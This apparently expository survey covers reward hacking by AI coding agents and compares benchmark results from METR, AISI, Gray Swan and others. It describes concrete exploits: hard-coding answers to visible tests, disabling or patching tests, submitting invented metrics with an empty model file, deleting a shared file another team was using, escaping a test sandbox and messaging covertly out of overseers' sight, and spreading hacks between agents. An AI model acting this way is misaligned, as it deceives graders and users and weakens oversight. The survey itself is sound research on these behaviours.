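Agents in video games usually found exploits by chance, over many runs. A coding agent can find one within a single run because it can read the program that checks its work and revise its attempts using the error messages. It may also already know an exploit. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that a model can learn from ordinary technical documentation how, for example, ending a program early affects a test.

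### Common exploits

The simplest exploit is to fit the answer to the visible tests. Suppose an agent has to write a program that converts Roman numerals, and the tests check only IV, IX and XL. A program that returns 4, 9 and 40 for those inputs and 0 for everything else will pass.

Agents can also interfere with the tests instead of fixing their code. They may delete a test, mark it as skipped, or change the testing software so that it records failures as passes. When the score depends on speed, they may tamper with the timer. They may also look for the solution, since a carelessly prepared copy of a project can still contain the later version with the bug fixed.

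An agent can also report work it never did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to prepare data, train a small prediction model and measure its accuracy. The agent read the checking program and found that it looked for three accuracy figures and a model file but never opened the file. The agent then made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short.

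Agents also make false reports outside tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study of transcripts from real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. The study found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the processes meant to check them, and that nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained severe cases. Calling this reward hacking is a slight stretch, because no test suite was scoring the sessions, but a user who believes a false report is in much the same position as a deceived grader.

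### METR's findings and the effect of instructions

In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent frontier models were hacking its tests. It also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
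| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences between the rows may be noise. But the hacking rate stayed high under every instruction, so the lack of an instruction against hacking doesn't fully explain it.

METR's cases are useful because other researchers can examine both the exploit and the scoring program. But *EvalSafetyGap* warns that the rates depend on the tasks and the harness, and that they can't be used to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training.

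Instructions had more effect in a later and larger study. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a stricter prompt sometimes increased cheating. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.

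### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark gives every model the same tasks, all of which can be solved honestly. The tasks involve processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. The agents work without internet access, and their prompt does not mention cheating. A program the agents cannot access checks the answers, and the benchmark uses fixed rules to search the logs for six kinds of exploit.

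Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and learned from the same initial text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and it was higher in all four families of tasks.

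This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but R1-Zero had both more reinforcement learning and less training on good examples than V3, so either difference could explain the gap. Thaman acknowledges this and adds that when models from the same company (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) are compared, those with more reasoning-focused reinforcement learning also had higher exploit rates. However, those models differ in many other ways.

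The smallest rates also call for some caution. Ten instances of a six-step task give about 60 scored steps for each model and family, so a single exploit would produce a rate of about 1.7 per cent. Yet Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for V3 in the four families. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is much too large for this discrepancy to matter, but a difference between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent is not meaningful.

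All 13 models exploited the harder versions of the tasks more often, although the increases for the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks were too small to be reliable individually. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 for the standard tasks. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when the honest solution becomes long enough relative to the shortcut.

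In another experiment, agents had to complete several steps in order. Exploits rose sharply once tasks reached five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agents couldn't check, because the grader used hidden data or its own measurements. The agents may have cheated more because they couldn't tell whether honest work would pass.

Closing loopholes with better-protected files and stricter checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and hardly changed task success. Monitoring the models' written reasoning would have caught fewer exploits than these changes prevented. Models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of their exploits, usually presented as ordinary efficiency, and none for the other 28 per cent.

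### The UK test of five models

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cheating by AI models in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke those rules or fell outside the task's scope and was meant as a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking the computer that runs the test instead of the simulated target.

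All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance alone could move each figure by about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and it suspects that training methods matter more than ability. Rogero cites two other studies that disagree about this. In a report from the coding company Cursor, more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's, while on a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models hacked less.

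AISI used another language model to find the cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower limits. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The table therefore shows how often models tried to cheat, rather than how often cheating inflated a published result.

When AISI asked the models about an attempt, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in other cases a model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

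The most extreme case came from a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible. One model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Gray Swan's results in December 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

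| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The newest models from Anthropic and Google also had lower rates than some of their predecessors, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour without a perfect reward. Google's improvement is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models may differ in more than age.

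Models with the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios can behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company that planned to use the first model for the task on which it always cheated could not rely on its low average.

The averages are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the ranking of the best models could easily change, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

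### Why the rates are not comparable

METR, AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks, with different opportunities to cheat, and counted different things. These tables therefore don't show that cheating fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 0.8 per cent in 2026.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks, with these invented results:

| What happened | Runs | Passed the tests? | Program works? |
|---|---|---|---|
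| Solved honestly | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Copied a leaked solution | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Disabled the tests | 10 | Yes | No |
| Looked for a leaked solution, found none | 10 | No | No |
| Failed honestly | 20 | No | No |

Three researchers could correctly report different hacking rates for the same 100 runs. One who counts forbidden acts would report 30 per cent, one who counts broken programs that passed would report 10 per cent, and one who measures the share of the 70 passes that involved cheating would report 29 per cent.

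Real studies differ in just these ways:

| Study | What the main figure counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Exploits in the logs, even if the answer is right | Scored steps and chains |
| AISI | Attempts to break the rules or leave the task's scope | Runs |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, including crossed boundaries | Runs, averaged over scenarios |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | Passes |
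| Hu and colleagues | Code that uses a known trick, passes a weak grader and fails a strict one | Usually submissions |

Counting acts and counting outcomes can lead to opposite verdicts, as one of Thaman's examples shows. An agent had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file, meant only for the grader, that already listed them, and copied the list. The answer was correct, so the run was a success by outcome, but it was recorded in the logs as an exploit. The run achieved its goal if that was to get the list, but not if it was to test or train the agent's ability to analyse a log.

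The reported rate of cheating can depend just as much on the denominator. Kouremetis found that 37.1 per cent of passes under the basic prompt involved cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of all attempts, 26.1 per cent honestly and 15.4 per cent by cheating. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by NIST, the US standards institute, had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs. Part of that gap may come from differences in models, prompts and internet access, and part from how thoroughly each auditor searched.

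A count of attempts can also include innocent behaviour. Gui tested whether agents would look for answers even when there were none to find. The agents worked on 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, without internet access or any later version of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui sensibly didn't count routine browsing of a project's history, but the most severe category includes listing the installed software libraries, which a programmer might do for honest reasons when a project won't build. Gui attributes the searching to earlier training in environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the models' training.

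Some researchers have tried to count reward hacking more reliably. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, language-model judges and automatic detection of edited test files, and checked them against human reviewers. The judges were very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids disputes over what happened, but it measures only how agents respond to the planted loopholes.

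### The deleted shared file

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it was reward hacking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache, a store of files that several teams used to build software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because its definition includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The case is less clear under the stricter test of whether the score came from a gap between the measure and the goal, because the agent did free up the space. It damaged something along the way, like the robot that broke a vase while delivering a box.

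But the vase was only in the robot's path, whereas the agent freed the space by deleting the file. If the cache also held plenty of abandoned files, the agent could have done the same job harmlessly, and its choice looks more like a careless side effect. If it could reach the target only by deleting a file in use, much of its apparent success came from a measure that ignored who needed the file, which would be much closer to reward hacking. Whether the agent could have discovered that the file was in use also matters, but more for judging whether it was careless than whether it was reward hacking.

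### From hacking tests to other misconduct

A model that cheats on coding tests wastes its developers' time, but it would be more worrying if learning to cheat also made it behave badly elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

Researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments where those methods worked. They tracked its behaviour on six tests of misconduct. Misconduct began to rise on all six when the model started to hack successfully in more than 2 per cent of its attempts. In a comparison run on the same environments, the researchers penalised hacking, and misconduct did not rise. The synthetic documents alone did not increase it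 either. These results are good evidence that the hacking itself, and not just the coding practice or the documents, caused the rise.

Rogero lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the results. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* describes one case in which the model deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. After ordinary safety training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

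The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still learn to hack, but it is less likely to misbehave in other ways. One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to break rules, unless its instructions allow the cheating. Strict prohibitions had the opposite effect in the study, because the model learned to hack in spite of them. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why inoculation works, and that later research found gaps in it.

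The study shows that hacking can spread into other misconduct, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked. Thaman cites related work by Taylor and colleagues, who trained models on examples of harmless hacks. Those models then hacked in new situations and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. According to Faisal, Anthropic again reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misconduct. Faisal does not say how large the effect was.

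### Hacks that pass between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, which gives an exploit another way to spread. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had already spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages. OpenAI closed those loopholes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

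An incident like this can't show how much the agents influenced one another, because nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, studied this in a controlled experiment. They trained small open-weight models on programming tasks with a weak grader that submitted code could trick into recording a pass. They then showed passing programs from these models to other models without this training, and asked those models to solve different tasks.

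A new program counted as a hack if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak grader, and failed a stricter grader that compared its answers directly with the correct ones. The table shows how often each model wrote a hack when shown ten example programs. Of the models that supplied the examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a file that changed how the testing software reported failures, while Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test early.

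| Model shown the examples | Hacks after Qwen's examples | Hacks after Gemma's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Small models could therefore lead much stronger ones to cheat. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's trick spread more easily because the added file looks like a normal part of a test setup, while a command that ends the program early looks out of place. Low hacking rates could also rise after a failed attempt. After seeing ten of Qwen's examples, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9 per cent of the cases where it failed at first and could revise its program using the error messages.

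The researchers also arranged agents in a chain, where each agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs. Across all tasks, hacks gradually made up a smaller share of the programs as honest solutions were added. On hard tasks, hacks sometimes persisted long after their original source was gone. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common, and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

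A simple formula explains why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs, and suppose it is small. An agent that sees k examples has a chance of about kx of seeing a hacked one. If it then copies the hack with probability θ, it produces about kxθ new hacks per attempt. If it also solves a share u of the tasks honestly, the next share of hacks is roughly:

new share = (kθ / u) × x

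Hacks spread when kθ/u is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and copies a hack 10 per cent of the time. If it solves 80 per cent of the tasks honestly, kθ/u is 0.625, and the share of hacks shrinks at each step. If it solves only 25 per cent, kθ/u is 2, and the share doubles. The approximation stops working once hacks become common, since they can't exceed 100 per cent of the programs.

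Hacks could also spread from one model to another without shared code. When a Qwen agent trained to hack wrote plans in plain language, every model that implemented them produced some hacks. When the planner and the programmer could both revise their work, the models hacked between 2.0 and 40.9 per cent of the problems, compared with at most 1.0 per cent when the planner had not learned to hack. Some agents that assigned work to others also favoured the hacking agent, because its record of passes looked good.

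Having the programmer review its own code reduced hacks for every model tested but usually didn't eliminate them. A separate reviewing agent worked better, and several reviewers blocked nearly all hacks, though they also rejected some correct programs. Most reviewers did worse when told that a program had passed the weak grader.

These rates come from a setting that Hu and colleagues built to let hacks spread. The tasks were difficult, the weak grader accepted three known tricks, and the source agents had learned about those tricks from synthetic documents before training against that grader. The receiving models had no further training and copied the hacks from their prompts, plans or shared memory. The experiment therefore shows that a hack can spread through a team's work, but not that it permanently changes the models that copy it.
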